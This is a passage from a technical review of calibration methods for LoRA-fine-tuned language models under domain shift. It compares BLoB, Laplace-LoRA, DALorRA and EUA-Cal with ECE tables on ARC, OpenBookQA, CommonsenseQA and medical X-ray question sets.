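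| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | College chemistry | College physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 12.55 | 22.20 | 16.47 | 21.72 | 29.60 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 8.70 | 5.84 | 8.51 | 10.76 | 13.91 |
| BLoB, mean weights only | 8.36 | 14.00 | 10.70 | 15.05 | 22.90 |
| BLoB, ten draws | 3.77 | 9.55 | 5.48 | 9.77 | 18.29 |

BLoB keeps between half and two thirds of its improvement on the new datasets when it uses only the mean weights. Random changes to the weights during training evidently limit overconfidence even without averaging at test time, so a developer can get part of the benefit with a single pass.

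Neither BLoB nor Laplace-LoRA is consistently better on the new sets. The chemistry test set is too small to show which is better on that subject. The reported accuracies imply that it has about 96 questions, and at that size and about 45% accuracy, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of roughly 9 points. Good calibration on a similar question set is weak evidence of good calibration on harder subjects, since BLoB's ECE is 5.5 points on ARC-Easy but 18.3 on college physics.

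Later methods mostly try to learn this uncertainty with fewer extra parameters or make it depend on the input. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. Training-Free Bayesianization searches for a suitable amount of random noise to add to the weights of an already trained LoRA model. C-LoRA adds modules that adjust the uncertainty for each input.

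Zhang and colleagues' own method, DALorRA, randomly switches off parts of the LoRA update. The update is a sum of $r$ simple components, and each gets a switch $z_j$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{j=1}^{r} z_j\, b_j a_j.$$

During training, the method learns the probability that each switch is on. At test time, it averages predictions over ten random settings of the switches. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and $r = 8$, it learns eight probabilities, whereas BLoB learns 32,768 variances.

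Lin and colleagues learn a distribution over a small random matrix that determines the LoRA weights. They report that this lowers ECE by up to 84%, with about 420,000 extra parameters and about 1.2 times the training time of ordinary LoRA. They also train with label smoothing, which may account for part of their method's low error.

### Anchoring to an early checkpoint

The finding that early checkpoints are better calibrated led Xie and colleagues to propose Early Uncertainty Anchored Calibration (EUA-Cal). It works as follows:

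1. Fine-tune with ordinary cross-entropy, use validation data to choose an early, well-calibrated checkpoint, and keep a frozen copy of it.
2. For each class, average the early model's feature vectors for the training examples, giving more weight to those whose correct label it considered more probable.
3. Turn each example's similarity to these averages into a second set of probabilities.
4. Continue training with penalties for departing from the early model's predictions and from the similarity-based probabilities.

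With $p^{\text{early}}$ and $q$ for these two sets of probabilities, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(p^{\text{early}} \,\|\, p) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p).$$

Like distillation, the penalties smooth the labels by an amount that depends on the example. Calibration depends on which checkpoint is used as the anchor. In-domain ECE on ARC-Challenge was 3.6 points with an early checkpoint and 9.7 with a later, more accurate one.

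The table gives ECE for Llama3-8B fine-tuned on ARC-Easy. IB-EDL trains the model to output an amount of evidence for each option and penalises excessive evidence.

| Method | ARC-Easy (in-domain) | ARC-Challenge | SciQ | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 6.54 | 18.25 | 6.72 | 25.42 |
| Label smoothing | 3.83 | 18.69 | 4.98 | 21.82 |
| Focal loss | 4.34 | 16.26 | 5.47 | 19.49 |
| Mixup | 6.16 | 17.85 | 6.14 | 23.78 |
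| IB-EDL | 2.53 | 11.14 | 3.17 | 16.05 |
| EUA-Cal | 1.67 | 9.25 | 2.50 | 12.48 |

EUA-Cal halves LoRA's calibration error on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, but its accuracy on ARC-Challenge is 2 points lower than LoRA's. Label smoothing has little effect on calibration error on those two datasets, and its improvement on SciQ depends on how predictions are binned. With equal-count bins, label smoothing's calibration error on SciQ is 7.7 points, compared with 6.6 for ordinary LoRA and 3.1 for EUA-Cal.

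The comparison omits temperature scaling, which could use the same validation data that EUA-Cal needs for choosing its checkpoint. If LoRA is overconfident throughout, a temperature that corrected it on ARC-Easy would lower its mean confidence there by about 6.5 points. As a rough estimate, the same reduction would leave an ECE of about 12 points on ARC-Challenge and 19 on CommonsenseQA. EUA-Cal's advantage over a temperature-scaled LoRA model might therefore be small on ARC-Challenge but larger on CommonsenseQA.

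### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

A developer could also skip fine-tuning and put a few solved examples in the prompt. Wang and colleagues tried this with three examples, using LLaMA-13b on CommonsenseQA. The prompted model was well calibrated but often wrong, while fine-tuning made it more accurate but overconfident in its mistakes. They did not test a change of domain in that comparison, and the tables of results under domain shift for Llama 2 and Llama 3 compare only fine-tuned models.

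*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) compares calibration with and without fine-tuning under domain shift, for a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. Its training images came from the MIMIC-CXR collection and its test images from PadChest. On the PadChest images, the base model has an ECE of 15.9 points. LoRA on all 34 layers raises this to 26.9, but a more selective version lowers it to between 10 and 13 and raises accuracy from 79% to 91%. Fine-tuning can improve or harm calibration on new data, depending on which weights it changes.

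Temperature scaling lowers the selective version's error to 3.6 points, but it probably requires labels from the new collection. The scaled result covers 732 of the 861 PadChest questions, which suggests that the other 129 were used to fit the temperature. An ensemble of LoRA models with different random seeds did not help on PadChest, where the individual models' accuracies ranged from 52% to 92%.

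Chatbot training can also affect calibration, so results for one unadapted model may not apply to another. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were notably poorly calibrated after training on human preferences. A comparison with a fine-tuned classifier therefore needs to specify whether the starting point is the original pretrained model or its chatbot version.

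### Encoder findings at larger scale

As with encoders, confidence falls too little when accuracy drops. Assuming Llama2-7B was overconfident throughout after 5,000 steps of fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, its mean confidence fell by 12 to 22 points on the four MMLU subjects, while its accuracy fell by 30 to 41. Temperature scaling also works much as it does with encoders. It removes more points of calibration error on most new sets than in-domain, but most of the error on those sets remains.

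The large models fine-tuned on the small science sets do not match the very low in-domain calibration errors of BERT and RoBERTa. Training set size is a likely reason, since the encoders were trained on 73,000 to 549,000 examples and the large models on a few thousand. Label smoothing worsened the encoders' in-domain calibration by making them underconfident, but it improved Llama3-8B's, probably because that model was much more overconfident to begin with.

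Xiao and colleagues found that dropout averaging lowered encoders' ECE more than an ensemble did. Results for Llama models are mixed. The ensemble did better in experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues. In *BLoB*, dropout averaging had the lower ECE on most in-domain datasets, but the ensemble did on new question sets. Any difference from the encoder results may not be due to model size, because the dropout settings differ and LoRA applies dropout only to its small added matrices.

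Joint training on masked words greatly reduced RoBERTa's error on tweets, but it does not carry over directly to Llama models, which, as Yang and colleagues point out, do not share the pretraining task it depends on. The nearest equivalent in these experiments is a penalty for departing from the pretrained model's answer probabilities, but Wang and colleagues give no exact figures for it on new question sets.

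The multiple-choice tests also do not show how large fine-tuned models behave when the domain shifts from captions to mixed genres or from Quora questions to tweets. They do not isolate the effect of model size, because Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B differ in pretraining and in the datasets used to test them. Their main results do not include a score for ranking right answers above wrong ones. Log loss partly reflects ranking, and on ARC-Challenge it is 0.95 for the uncorrected model, 0.90 with temperature scaling and 0.85 with Laplace-LoRA. Most of Laplace-LoRA's improvement over the uncorrected model could therefore come from better ranking, from confidence closer to accuracy, or from both.
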